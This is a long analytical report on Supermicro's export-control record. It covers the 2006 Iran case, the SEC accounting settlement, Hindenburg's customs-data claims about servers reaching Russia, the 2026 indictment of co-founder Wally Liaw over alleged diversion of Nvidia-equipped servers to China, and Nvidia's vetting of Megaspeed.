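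BIS also pursued the company's senior director of strategic sales, who paid $60,000 to settle. *BIS Fines Supermicro Employee $60,000 for Exports to Iran* (Burns, 2007) reports that the charging letter alleged he had written to Supermicro employees about the embargo and later described one of the shipments in an email as "motherboards to Iran".

That is hard to reconcile with Liang's later explanation. In a 2008 New York Times interview, he blamed the offence on inexperience, saying the young company "didn't know every regulation". Supermicro was eight years old when it made the sales. In its plea, the company admitted only that it knew the destination, not that it knew the law. But if the allegation about the letter is right, its sales staff knew the law too.

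The case was small, and Supermicro started a new export control programme in February 2004, more than two years before the plea. The government monitored its exports from then on and found no further violations. No founder was charged. Still, after 2006 the company knew from experience that a distributor in a permitted country could forward its goods to a forbidden one.

### The accounting scandal and the people who came back

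In August 2017 Supermicro announced that it could not file its annual report on time. The board's audit committee was investigating how the company booked sales. Liaw resigned in January 2018, along with the chief financial officer, Howard Hideshima, and the head of worldwide sales. Nasdaq suspended trading in the shares in August 2018 and delisted them in March 2019. Supermicro filed corrected accounts and returned to the exchange in January 2020.

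The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, charged Supermicro and Hideshima in August 2020. The SEC (2020) found that executives had pushed employees to maximise revenue at the end of each quarter without building adequate accounting controls. Supermicro had booked sales of goods that were still in warehouses, shipped orders before customers authorised them and sent out misassembled machines. Supermicro paid $17.5 million to settle and Hideshima paid more than $350,000, both without admitting or denying the findings. Liang, whom the SEC did not charge with misconduct, repaid $2.1 million in profits from selling shares.

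The SEC's case was about accounting, not exports, but it is relevant because both accounting controls and export checks sometimes require a company to delay a sale that its salespeople want to complete. A company that let quarterly targets override one control may let them override the other. That is a reason to examine the export programme, but it is not evidence of what an examination would find.

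Several of those who had left soon returned. A former vice-president of sales came back in October 2020, two months after the settlement. Liaw became an adviser in May 2021, a full-time senior executive in August 2022 and a director again in December 2023. Hideshima, the only one of them whom the SEC had charged, became a consultant in May 2023 for Ablecom, a Supermicro supplier run by one of Liang's brothers. Supermicro itself hired him as a consultant in June 2024 and later ended the arrangement.

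### What Hindenburg reported

Hindenburg Research, a short seller, published *Super Micro* on 27 August 2024 after a three-month investigation. It interviewed former employees, customers, distributors and competitors, and reviewed lawsuits, customs data and company registers in several countries.

Most of the report is about accounting and business quality, and those claims do not show whether Supermicro complied with export controls. It cites a former manager's lawsuit and interviews with unnamed salespeople to allege that Supermicro had gone back to booking incomplete sales. It also describes $983 million in disclosed payments over three years to two suppliers controlled by Liang's brothers, undisclosed dealings with other family companies, and customer complaints about faulty servers.

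The report's export findings are in its last part and mainly concern Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States required licences, which it would generally refuse, for most computer exports to Russia. Supermicro said it had stopped all sales there. Hindenburg Research checked this against more than 45,000 transactions in Tradesparq, a commercial database of customs records. It found $60.7 million of Supermicro products going to Russia in the roughly 26 months before the invasion and about $210 million in the 28 months after. That is a rise from about $2.4 million a month to $7.4 million, so the report's data support its claim that shipments tripled.

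Supermicro appeared to have stopped exporting to Russia directly, as it said. At least 235 other companies had taken over, many of them in Turkey, China and the United Arab Emirates. The report describes several of the routes in detail:

| Exporter | Buyer in Russia | Declared value | Exporter's link to Supermicro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Development International, California | Niagara Computers | $5.8 million | Finance chief held the same post at an authorised Supermicro partner |
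| Koc Gemicilik, Turkey | Niagara Computers | $32.1 million | None shown |
| Two other new Turkish companies | Niagara Computers | $8.3 million | None shown |
| Beiliande, Shenzhen and Hong Kong | Asilan and others | $10.25 million | Authorised partner on Supermicro's website |
| Mostly a new Hong Kong company | Vneshekostil | $29.4 million | None shown |

Niagara, a Moscow company, had distributed Supermicro products since at least 1999 and bought them directly from Supermicro until the day Russia invaded Ukraine. Niagara says it worked on a supercomputer at the Kurchatov Institute, a state research centre whose work includes nuclear weapons. Less than five months after the direct shipments ended, a Californian company called Business Development International began sending Supermicro goods to Niagara from an office two miles from Supermicro's headquarters. Business Development International's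 chief executive was also Niagara's chairman and majority owner, and its finance chief confirmed to a researcher by telephone that he ran both companies.

On China, the report concentrates on a joint venture between Supermicro, which owned 30 per cent, and Fiberhome, a Chinese state-controlled telecoms company, which owned the rest. In 2020 the United States put Fiberhome on the Entity List over its role in the surveillance of Uyghurs. Exports to foreign parties on the list need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. In the three financial years after the listing, Supermicro sold the joint venture $196.4 million of components. Supermicro argued that the sales were lawful because the joint venture itself was not on the list, and Hindenburg Research cites no rule that extended the listing to a company just because Fiberhome owned it. Supermicro's banks were more cautious, and in 2022 they barred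 it from using their loans to invest in the joint venture or support it directly.

The Hindenburg report does not claim that restricted AI chips had reached China. About 88 per cent of the sales to the joint venture came before July 2022, before the AI chip controls existed.

### What the customs data can prove

To get from these records to the conclusion that Supermicro broke export law takes several steps, and the evidence gets thinner with each one.

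Hindenburg Research searched the data for Supermicro's name as exporter, importer and brand, so Supermicro may not have been the seller in every record it found. A record could appear just because a Turkish trader had typed "Supermicro" into the description of the goods. Since the direct shipments had stopped, someone else sent nearly all of the $210 million in goods. Some headings in the report nevertheless call them "Super Micro exports".

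The records also cover only shipments into Russia, so they do not show where Koc Gemicilik got its servers. It could have bought them from Supermicro, a distributor or a reseller several sales removed from the company. The report describes the new Turkish companies as "an unmissable warning sign" for anyone doing basic checks, which assumes that Supermicro dealt with them directly. Exporters with any documented tie to Supermicro account for about $16 million, or 8 per cent, of the table's total.

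The dollar figures may understate or overstate the trade. Tradesparq has no data from some countries, so the real total may have been larger. But the figures are values declared at customs, and wartime scarcity pushed prices up, so part of the increase may reflect higher prices for the same number of machines. In the report, the 2023 shipments equal 4.9 per cent of Supermicro's sales outside the United States, but they are valued at the prices intermediaries charged, which may differ greatly from what Supermicro was paid.

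The Russian controls covered ordinary computers as well as advanced ones, so it is easier to tell whether these goods were restricted than it would be for goods sent to China. Almost two-thirds of the shipments by value fell under a customs code that BIS had put on its list of high-priority goods for the Russian military. The code is broad and the report does not classify individual models, so some shipments may have needed closer analysis, especially since most of the goods originated in Taiwan. But it is hard to believe that most of the $210 million in servers and parts went to Russia lawfully. The few records that name a processor list older Intel and AMD models, none of them AI chips.

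The Hindenburg report's argument is weakest in its last step, which infers what Supermicro knew from where its goods went. The report's most quoted figure is that at least 46 companies that handled Supermicro products on their way into Russia were on US sanctions lists or watchlists by August 2024. Only nine appear to have handled the products after being listed. If Supermicro had screened the other 37 at the time, it would probably have found nothing. Koc Gemicilik's last recorded shipment, for example, was in December 2023, and the United States sanctioned the company in June 2024.

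The Californian route is much better evidence. If Supermicro sold to Business Development International in the summer of 2022, its staff were supplying a company whose chief executive also ran a Russian firm that had been Supermicro's customer for more than twenty years. Even a brief check of the buyer's ownership should have revealed this. Selling in those circumstances would come close to knowledge as the EAR defines it. But the report shows only the shipments out of California, not any earlier sale by Supermicro, and outsiders cannot get the invoice that would prove one.

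Supermicro had chosen the distributor Beiliande as a partner, so it could have asked where the servers were going. Beiliande's recorded shipments to Russia ran from November 2022 to November 2023, and in August 2024 it was still on the "where to buy" page of Supermicro's website. This suggests carelessness more than conspiracy. So does the website's export policy, which Supermicro had not updated since 2020 and which omitted Russia from its list of countries under sanctions or heightened scrutiny.

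### How far to trust a short seller

Hindenburg Research disclosed at the top of its report that it had bet that Supermicro's share price would fall. The disclaimer at the end adds that it would keep trading after publication and might by then hold the opposite position. It could therefore profit within days, long before anyone established whether its claims were true. An exposed fabrication would damage its reputation and invite a lawsuit. Those risks give it a reason not to invent records, but they do little to discourage exaggeration.

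The export section has the faults we would expect from this. Hindenburg says that shipments in 2023 were 9.6 times those in 2021, but the 2021 figure in its own footnote gives a multiple of about 8.4. Using 2021 as the baseline also makes the increase look larger, because shipments were low that year. The other 14 months before the invasion account for three-quarters of the pre-war total. Hindenburg puts the count of 46 listed companies in a headline but gives the much smaller number that traded after being listed only at the end of a later passage.

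Readers can spot these problems because the report gives its search terms, names the companies and explains the gaps in its data. Anyone with a Tradesparq subscription could repeat the search. The accounting sections depend more on anonymous former employees, so the short seller's motive is a bigger problem for those claims than for the customs figures. In the export section, the motive matters most where the report infers from the records what Supermicro must have known.

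### The company's reply and the auditor's exit

Supermicro at first declined to comment on "rumors and speculation". On 3 September, in an open letter to customers signed by Liang, Supermicro (2024) said the report contained "false or inaccurate statements" and misleading presentations of information that was already public. The company also pointed out that short sellers publish such reports to push the share price down. It did not mention Russia or identify any specific errors in the letter, but promised to address the claims "in due course".

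Supermicro's auditor, EY, told the board's audit committee in late July, a month before the Hindenburg report, that it was worried about governance, transparency and internal controls. EY resigned on 24 October, partway through its first audit of the company. It wrote in its resignation letter that it could no longer rely on what management and the audit committee told it, according to ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*. Supermicro disagreed with EY's decision to resign.

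EY's doubts about management deserve more weight than a short seller's because an auditor that resigns loses a large client and gains nothing when the shares fall. But those doubts concerned financial reporting, and the public part of EY's resignation letter contains no accusation of an export violation. Supermicro later disclosed that the Justice Department and the SEC had both sent it subpoenas in late 2024, after the short seller's allegations. The subpoenas show that officials had questions, but they are not findings of wrongdoing.

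The evidence since then has mostly favoured the company on the accounting. Supermicro (2025) filed its overdue accounts in February 2025, with a new auditor, and did not have to restate any earlier ones.

### What the board's review examined

After EY raised its concerns, the board set up a special committee whose only member was Susie Giordano, a lawyer who joined the board in August 2024 to lead it. Super Micro Computer's *Form 8-K* (2024), filed with the SEC on 2 December, reports that the law firm Cooley and the forensic accountants Secretariat collected 9 million documents from 89 people and held 68 interviews over more than three months. The investigation had cost $18.6 million by February 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

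The review covered exports, but less thoroughly than these totals suggest. The committee looked at 11 export transactions that EY had noted, compared with 52 sales for the accounting questions. It also looked at "certain allegations" from the short seller's report, but did not specify which. It searched the emails and documents of 34 people and relied partly on work that other law firms had done for the company, some of it within the compliance process that the committee was supposed to assess.

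It saw no evidence that anyone at Supermicro had tried to get around export controls or knew that products might be diverted. It also did not identify any products sold to Russian customers, or shipped to Russia, in breach of the rules in force at the time. It concluded that the company appeared to have a "reasonable program" for export compliance.

The committee's finding and the customs data could both be right, even though they appear to contradict each other. If the committee checked Supermicro's own sales, it would have found legal deliveries to distributors in permitted countries and no sales to Russia. The customs records cover shipments made after those sales. To settle the matter, the committee would have had to search the company's order books for the intermediaries named in the report, then ask its distributors who had bought the servers. The filing does not mention either step.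 One critic interviewed by CFO Dive suggested that the company release the full findings if it wanted to reassure investors.

The committee's recommendations reveal more than its verdict on exports. David Weigand was both chief financial officer and chief compliance officer, and the committee found that combining the jobs had weakened oversight of the rehired employees. Safeguards around them had lapsed at times, and some of the instructions were vague. The committee recommended that Supermicro, which had just reported quarterly sales of $5.3 billion, appoint a separate compliance chief, a general counsel and a new chief financial officer, and hire more lawyers.

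Weigand held both jobs, so he was ultimately responsible for compliance and also responsible for the company's financial results. This is much the same conflict as when a sales manager runs compliance. None of the recommendations dealt with export screening or checks on resellers.

The board accepted all of them, but Weigand was still chief financial officer in August 2026, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026). By then prosecutors had charged Liaw over an alleged diversion scheme that was under way during the review. Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

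### A fair judgment in late 2024

An observer in December 2024 did not know about those charges, which concern AI servers and China and so neither confirm nor refute the short seller's findings about Russia. The public evidence at the time made it very likely that intermediaries were diverting Supermicro products to Russia on a large scale. It was unclear whether Supermicro had been deceived, had been careless or had helped. Carelessness was probably the best guess, because the company had kept an authorised partner whose shipments to Russia were visible in a commercial database.

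There was no comparable evidence about AI chips, so a claim that Supermicro's Nvidia servers were going to China would have been a guess. But the suspected weakness was that Supermicro did not find out what happened to servers after a distributor or reseller bought them, and that would matter as much for a reseller in Southeast Asia as for one in Turkey. The company was selling far more valuable machines than in 2022, and one executive was in charge of both finance and compliance.

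That was enough to justify closer checks. Nvidia could have asked who the end users were behind Supermicro's largest reseller orders, and BIS could have sent inspectors to check whether the servers were at those end users' sites. Once the report named the intermediaries, Supermicro could no longer claim to be unaware of the allegations against them, and any later sale to one of them, or to a distributor known to supply them, would have been much harder to excuse.

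## The diversion charges over Supermicro servers, 2024 to 2026

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment charging Wally Liaw, the Supermicro co-founder who had rejoined its board in December 2023, and two other men with conspiring to divert Nvidia-equipped servers to China. The indictment made specific allegations about AI chips, which had been missing in late 2024. According to the prosecutors, Supermicro's compliance staff had doubts about the customer, held up its shipments and audited it, but the sales continued.

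No jury has heard that account. One defendant has pleaded guilty, Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the others are at large. The US Department of Justice press release announcing the case, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, states that every fact in it is an allegation.

### The defendants and the servers

| Defendant | Role | Position in December 2026 |
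|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw | Co-founder, director and senior vice-president of business development at Supermicro | Pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | General manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office | Fugitive |
| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | Outside broker and contractor | Pleaded guilty in October 2026 |
| Shuwei "Sam" Shao | Chinese businessman, added to the case on 8 December 2026 | Fugitive |

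The March indictment refers only to a "U.S. Manufacturer", but Supermicro confirmed the same day that the men were two of its employees and a contractor. It described Chang as a sales manager, a less senior title than the one prosecutors gave him.

Prosecutors charged each of the first three men with conspiring to violate the export control statute, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The first count carries up to 20 years in prison and the others up to five years each. Because conspiracy is an agreement to break the law, prosecutors can prove it without tracing every server to its destination. To show what the defendants intended, they rely heavily on encrypted messages about quantities, delivery addresses in China and how to keep the compliance team from finding out.

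According to the US Department of Justice, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers from Supermicro as if for Company-1's own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Company-1 then sent them on to China through a logistics firm. Neither the defendants nor Supermicro had a licence to export the servers to China.

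If Company-1 had been a local end user, Supermicro would probably not have needed a licence under the rules at the time. The scheme therefore depended on the claim that Company-1 was the end user. Prosecutors allege that the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records to support that claim so that Supermicro would approve the orders.

Company-1 quickly became an important customer. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* reports that in the fourth quarter of Supermicro's 2024 financial year, which ended in June 2024, Company-1 was its eleventh-largest customer and brought in about $99.7 million. That was just under 2 per cent of Supermicro's sales for the quarter. Prosecutors say Company-1 spent about $2.5 billion over 2024 and 2025, compared with the roughly $800 million it would have spent at that quarter's rate.

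The $2.5 billion in the March press release is the value of everything Company-1 bought from Supermicro in those two years, though headlines often describe all of it as smuggled. The FBI describes a conspiracy to sell "billions of dollars' worth" of servers to Chinese buyers, but the release gives a value only for the diverted shipments between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of servers assembled in the United States went to China in those few weeks, about five times what Company-1 had spent in the whole of the June 2024 quarter.

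### What the compliance staff did

As Company-1's purchases increased, Supermicro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. The team's job was to check that the servers were with the declared end user, and Company-1 was an obvious customer to check because its purchases were growing so fast.

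Judging by the false answers that prosecutors describe, the staff seems to have asked sensible questions about Company-1's sales and operations, and about whether it had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying. Prosecutors allege that the defendants drafted the false answers together, and that Chang helped produce false lease agreements showing data-centre capacity that Company-1 did not have.

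Prosecutors allege that Chang also interfered with the audits by working with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access and by arranging for an auditor described in the indictment as "friendly". They also allege that the defendants presented stand-in equipment in place of servers that had already gone to China, at an audit in August 2025 and again for a US Commerce Department inspection that December.

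Liaw and Chang also tried to get the holds lifted, according to the indictment. Prosecutors allege, in a passage quoted by CRN, that the defendants "pressured certain of the U.S. Manufacturer's compliance team members" to authorise shipments while questions about Company-1 were still open. No hold seems to have ended the sales.

How badly this reflects on the programme depends partly on when the first hold came, but the Justice Department's release gives a date only for the August 2025 audit. If the staff were already auditing Company-1 in late 2024, $510 million of servers left for China after Supermicro's own employees had doubted the buyer, which suggests that the team did not have enough authority. If their doubts began only in the summer of 2025, they were slow, because Company-1 had been one of the largest customers for a year, and the delay suggests that they were not looking hard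 enough at the biggest accounts.

The August 2025 audit came three months after BIS had recommended site visits or independent auditors for this kind of sale. Supermicro did make a visit, but an auditor whom the Taiwan office had arranged, and who could see only what Chang and the customer chose to show, would not have been meaningfully independent. It is unclear whether the officials who came in December did better, because the Justice Department describes the preparations for their visit as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether it worked. A grand jury indicted the men three months after the December visit.

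### The warning signs, date by date

The table compares what Supermicro's staff could have seen, if the allegations are right, with the closest warning in BIS's published guidance.

| Date | What the company could see | Closest published warning |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2024 | Company-1 spends $99.7 million in a quarter and ranks eleventh | An order that does not fit the buyer's line of business, from BIS's general list |
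| First holds, date not public | Doubt about where Company-1 can install the servers | Unknown installation site |
| Late April to mid-May 2025 | $510 million of servers in about three weeks | From 13 May 2025: a significant rise in orders, and a data centre that cannot affirm its capacity |
| August 2025 | Auditors visit a rented warehouse | Delivery to a business with no use for the goods |
| December 2025 | US officials inspect Company-1's purchases | None |

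In mid-2024 the signs of diversion were weak. Demand for AI servers was growing everywhere, and a Southeast Asian company that spent $100 million in a quarter might have been building a cloud business. BIS had not yet published its red flags for AI chips. A careful seller would still have asked for the data centre's address, because BIS has long advised exporters in its general guidance to ask whether an order makes sense for the buyer.

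The spring 2025 shipments should have been much harder to explain. At $300,000 for a server with eight H200 chips, $510 million buys 1,700 servers. Running them takes about 17 megawatts before cooling, which is more than the 10 megawatts at which BIS tells sellers to look harder at a data centre. Some of the servers contained Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which cost more but also use more power, so the total power would not be very different. A site of that size needs a large grid connection, which is much harder to fake than a lease, and an engineer could have asked the local utility about it.

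The guidance with these tests came out on 13 May 2025, when most of the $510 million worth of servers had probably already shipped, so it would be unfair to blame Supermicro for not following it in April. Honest buyers in Southeast Asia also had good reason to take delivery quickly, because the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take practical effect on 15 May. A compliance officer who asked about the rush might have heard that explanation and found it plausible, but she would not have learned from it where the servers were going to run.

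By August 2025 these excuses no longer applied. The guidance was three months old, the spring orders had been delivered, and the auditors were inspecting a warehouse. AI servers lose value quickly, and a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them normally wants them running within weeks. Construction or power problems can delay installation, so servers in storage do not prove diversion. But the staff now had a customer that had made very large purchases, had doubtful data-centre capacity and was apparently not using the machines, and each of these facts made the others harder to explain innocently.

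The behaviour of Supermicro's own executives may have been the clearest warning sign, but none of the eleven red flags in the 2025 guidance covers it, because the guidance is only about customers. If a senior vice-president repeatedly asks the compliance team to release one customer's orders, and a general manager wants to choose the auditor, the team has important information about the sale that no screening software would detect.

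### An executive who could overrule the controls

Liaw wasn't in charge of compliance at Supermicro, but he had power over the people who were. In Gerut's (2026) *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*, Brian Burke, a litigator who has led many internal investigations, said that lawyers look for the "heart and mind" of a company in its founders, senior management and board, and that Supermicro had "all of that in one person".

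If a compliance officer had put a hold on Company-1 and Liaw had asked her to lift it, she would have had to go over his head to keep it. The chief executive, Charles Liang, had co-founded the company with Liaw, and both men sat on the board with Liang's wife, Sara Liu. Liang and Liu together owned 13.5 per cent of the company, and Liaw and his wife owned 2.6 per cent. At the end of 2024 the chief compliance officer was also the finance chief, who had his own reasons to want large orders to go through. Prosecutors have not accused Liang, Liu or the finance chief of anything, and any of them might have supported her, but she would have taken a considerable risk by asking.

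Executives who want to defeat a compliance control have the advantage of knowing how it works. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang could see the compliance department's questions and helped write the customer's replies, whereas a smuggler outside the company would have had to guess the questions. A larger compliance team or better screening might therefore not have helped much. Supermicro needed rules that only someone outside the sales organisation could release a hold and that the audit committee must be told about any hold on a top customer. It also needed auditors whom the compliance team chose and paid.

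The board had a chance to find the problem in 2024, when its special committee reviewed export controls and the rehiring of people who had left in 2018, including Liaw. Company-1 was allegedly buying servers for China during the same months, but the committee reported no sign that anyone was trying to get around the controls. Gerut (2026) points out in *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest* that the company did not mention China when it told investors about the review. A sample drawn from the largest customers in Southeast Asia would have been much more likely to include Company-1 than the 11 export transactions the committee checked.

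### The company's account and the board's investigation

Supermicro said from the first day that the men had broken its rules. In its statement of 19 March, it called their alleged conduct "a contravention of the Company's policies and compliance controls" and said that it had a "robust compliance program". It put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. Liaw resigned from the board the next day, as the share price fell about 30 per cent. A week later, Liang wrote to stakeholders that he was "deeply saddened and shocked" and argued that the three had deceived the company.

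Much in the indictment supports the claim that Supermicro was a victim. Prosecutors describe false documents and staged inspections meant to deceive the company's own compliance team, which suggests that the team was not part of the scheme. But Supermicro also collected the revenue from the sales. Jay Clayton, then the US attorney in charge of the case, said that the defendants acted "to drive sales and generate revenues". This matters because a company can be criminally liable for the acts of employees who intend partly to benefit it. Since Liaw was a director, Supermicro would also find it hard to argue that it did not know what he knew.

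On 20 March, more than a year after the special committee had recommended a separate compliance chief, Supermicro appointed DeAnna Luna as acting chief compliance officer. She had been its vice-president for global trade and sanctions compliance since 2024. If her staff placed the holds, she may have had the best record on Company-1 of anyone at the company. But she had also been responsible for trade compliance while the alleged scheme was running, and Supermicro then asked her and its general counsel, Yitai Hu, to review the trade compliance programme. It helps that the findings were to go straight to the independent directors. In her new job Luna reported to Hu, who reported to Liang, so a future dispute over a large order would still reach the chief executive before the board.

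The independent directors began a separate investigation of the sales themselves. Scott Angel led it with Tally Liu, the chair of the audit committee, and they hired the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the consultancy AlixPartners. Angel, who had spent 37 years at the accounting firm Deloitte, joined the board in March 2025, too late to take part in the 2024 review. Liu had been a director since 2019, so he was partly investigating events that had happened under his own board's supervision.

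Supermicro (2026) announced on 20 August that the investigation was complete. According to Dow Jones' *Super Micro Completes Probe, Clears Senior Management in Alleged Smuggling Scheme*, the directors found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme or of any actual diversion. Webull's *Super Micro Board Clears Management in Export Probe, Takes Compliance Actions* reports that they also found no evidence that the company had sold controlled products directly to known restricted parties or places, or that its accounts were unreliable.

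These findings are narrow. They concern "current" senior management, which does not include Liaw, and direct sales to known restricted parties, which nobody had accused Supermicro of making. The allegation was that it sold to an intermediary that hid the real buyers, and the finding is consistent with that. The result is still evidence in Liang's favour, because outside lawyers looked for signs that he knew and say they found none. But the directors could not compel Liaw to speak to them once he had left the company, and Chang was a fugitive.

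The investigation did find problems at lower levels of the company. Supermicro fired employees in sales, technical support and business development, according to The Circuit. In May, Gerut had reported that Liang insisted "no one" beyond the indicted employees was involved. The dismissals do not necessarily contradict him, because a company may fire people for carelessness or ignoring procedures, but they make it harder to see the affair as the work of two employees and a contractor whom everyone else had reason to trust. Chen (2026), in *Supermicro*, reported in July that the company had also suspended staff in connection with a separate Taiwanese investigation in which it says it is a cooperating party.

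Supermicro took longer to act on the 2024 committee's other main recommendation, which was to replace its finance chief, David Weigand. The technology investor Mark Long took over the job in October 2026, 22 months after the board accepted the advice, according to Gerut's (2026) *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024*.

### A guilty plea and a fourth defendant

Sun at first pleaded not guilty, but he changed his plea to guilty in a Manhattan court on 8 October 2026. The change became public the next day, according to Freifeld (2026) in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, a Reuters report. He admitted four counts: the three conspiracies in the March indictment and a new count concerning obstruction of justice. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that he pleaded under a deal with prosecutors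 and that the court will sentence him in September 2027.

Until October, only prosecutors' allegations supported the claim that there was a scheme to send Supermicro servers to China. Sun, facing prison, has now admitted taking part in it. People sometimes plead guilty to reduce their risk, but it would be surprising if Sun had admitted four felonies over a scheme that did not exist. His plea does not establish what Liaw knew. Liaw's jury will have to decide that on other evidence, which may include Sun's testimony.

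The scheme's start date is less certain. Freifeld dates it to around 2024, while China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), a summary of Reuters reporting, gives October 2023. If the earlier date is right, the scheme was already under way when Liaw rejoined the board in December 2023.

Liaw's trial has been moved from November 2026 to March 2027. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the delay came after Liaw's lawyer said a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro, possibly over matters relevant to the defence. The subpoena does not mean that prosecutors intend to charge the company. But Liaw's interests now conflict with Supermicro's, because the company says he deceived it, and any record showing that colleagues knew about the orders and approved them would help him.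 His trial may therefore give outsiders their first look at the compliance team's emails.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment that replaced the earlier one and added Shuwei Shao, a 52-year-old Chinese citizen, as a defendant. The US Department of Justice's announcement, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), alleges that the defendants diverted servers on behalf of customers including Megaspeed, the Singapore company that once bought from Nvidia. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that Shao, Liaw and Chang each face the same three types of conspiracy count as in March, and puts the number of servers at more than 1,000.

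Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for servers, coordinated their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide that he was ordering for Megaspeed and Chinese customers. One of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors also say that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. Oreskovic writes in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026) that the case appears to be the first in which US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling. Neither AFP nor Oreskovic identifies Megaspeed as Company-1.

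The new allegations raise the question of where the money came from, which the 2025 red flags leave out. A young or middle-sized company that orders hundreds of millions of dollars of servers in a few weeks needs a lender, an investor or a customer that pays in advance. If that backer is a Chinese businessman with a defence company, the seller has learned more than it could from any end-user certificate. Banks routinely ask for evidence of the source of funds, and a server maker could do the same before accepting a nine-figure order.

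### Did the compliance programmes fail?

David Rybicki, a defence lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that "obviously there were serious compliance failures" at Supermicro and that the compliance function had apparently not detected the diversion scheme. He also called the scheme sophisticated, which is close to the company's own defence that determined insiders can evade a reasonable compliance programme.

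Rybicki's second point seems too harsh on the staff. If the indictment is accurate, they picked out the right customer, asked about the right subject and stopped some shipments for a time. They lacked the power to make the stop permanent and a way to check the answers without relying on the suspects. By the Justice Department's criteria, and on these allegations, the programme was tolerably designed but had too little authority and did not work in practice. The company calls the programme "robust", but that is hard to accept when its largest known test ended with hundreds of millions of dollars of servers in China.

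The Company-1 case is limited evidence about Supermicro's compliance programme as a whole, because it involves one customer and outsiders cannot see the cases the programme stopped. It carries more weight than a case involving a smaller customer would, because Company-1 was among Supermicro's biggest buyers and companies design their checks to be strictest where the most is at stake.

So far prosecutors have charged only individuals. Lawyers writing on Mondaq observe that this is unusual in export cases, where the authorities have more often settled with the company and installed an outside monitor. Charging executives may deter other executives more than a fine on their employer would. But Supermicro has no outside monitor, so the public has to rely largely on the company's own account of how it has repaired its controls.

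The case against Nvidia is less direct. Oreskovic notes that the charges do not accuse Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of involvement, though they add to questions about how much he knew of the diversion. Nvidia supplies Supermicro with chips to fill its customers' orders. These chips were scarce in 2024 and 2025, and because Nvidia decided who got them, it was in a good position to ask who they were for. Critics can fairly say that Nvidia should have wanted to know about a little-known Southeast Asian company that was taking servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and asked to see the data centre.

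Nvidia responded in March that "strict compliance is a top priority" and that it works closely with customers and the government. It said diversion is "a losing proposition" because it does not service or support diverted systems, and it called the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective". The lack of support probably inconveniences Chinese buyers, but it evidently did not deter them if they took half a billion dollars of servers in a few weeks.

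In early December Huang gave a different answer, testifying under oath to the US Senate's banking committee that diversion is difficult for Nvidia to control because it probably happens at the level of its "customer's customer's customer". That description fits this case. Supermicro was Nvidia's customer, Company-1 was Supermicro's, and the buyers in China came after that. Nvidia could hardly have been expected to know those buyers, but nearly all the warning signs concerned Company-1, which was one step closer and whose name Nvidia could have got by asking Supermicro.

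## Nvidia and its customer Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. Nvidia approved it as a partner and sent staff to its data centres, and Jensen Huang knew the woman who ran it. Huang told senators that diversion happens at the level of a "customer's customer's customer". That is a fair description of the Supermicro case, but Megaspeed was much closer to Nvidia.

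Megaspeed denies breaking any law. No court has ruled on where its chips went, and by 8 December 2026 prosecutors had not charged the company itself. But in early December Congress questioned Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, under oath, and two House committees published the transcripts. Outsiders can learn more from them about how Nvidia vetted Megaspeed than is usually public before a trial.

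### A new company with a very large order

Megaspeed began in 2023 as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, according to Tom's Hardware. By 2024 Megaspeed's head was Alice Huang, who was little known in the AI industry and is not related to Jensen Huang. By the middle of that year, Megaspeed had committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia processors over the next twelve months.

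Nvidia reportedly approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days. That is long enough to look up a company's registration and screen its directors against US lists, but not to inspect a data centre or find out how a start-up can afford a $2 billion order. Approving a partner is separate from approving an order, so Nvidia could still have investigated further before any chips shipped.

Press reports put Megaspeed's total purchases at $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, for more than 136,000 chips. That is about $35,000 a chip, which is plausible for chips sold in complete servers, so the two figures are at least consistent. Megaspeed became Nvidia's biggest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. An October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put the purchases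 at nearly 2 per cent of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales in the previous year.

In eight-chip servers, 136,000 chips need about 170 megawatts of power, not counting cooling. This is far more than the 10 megawatts at which BIS advises a closer look at a data centre.

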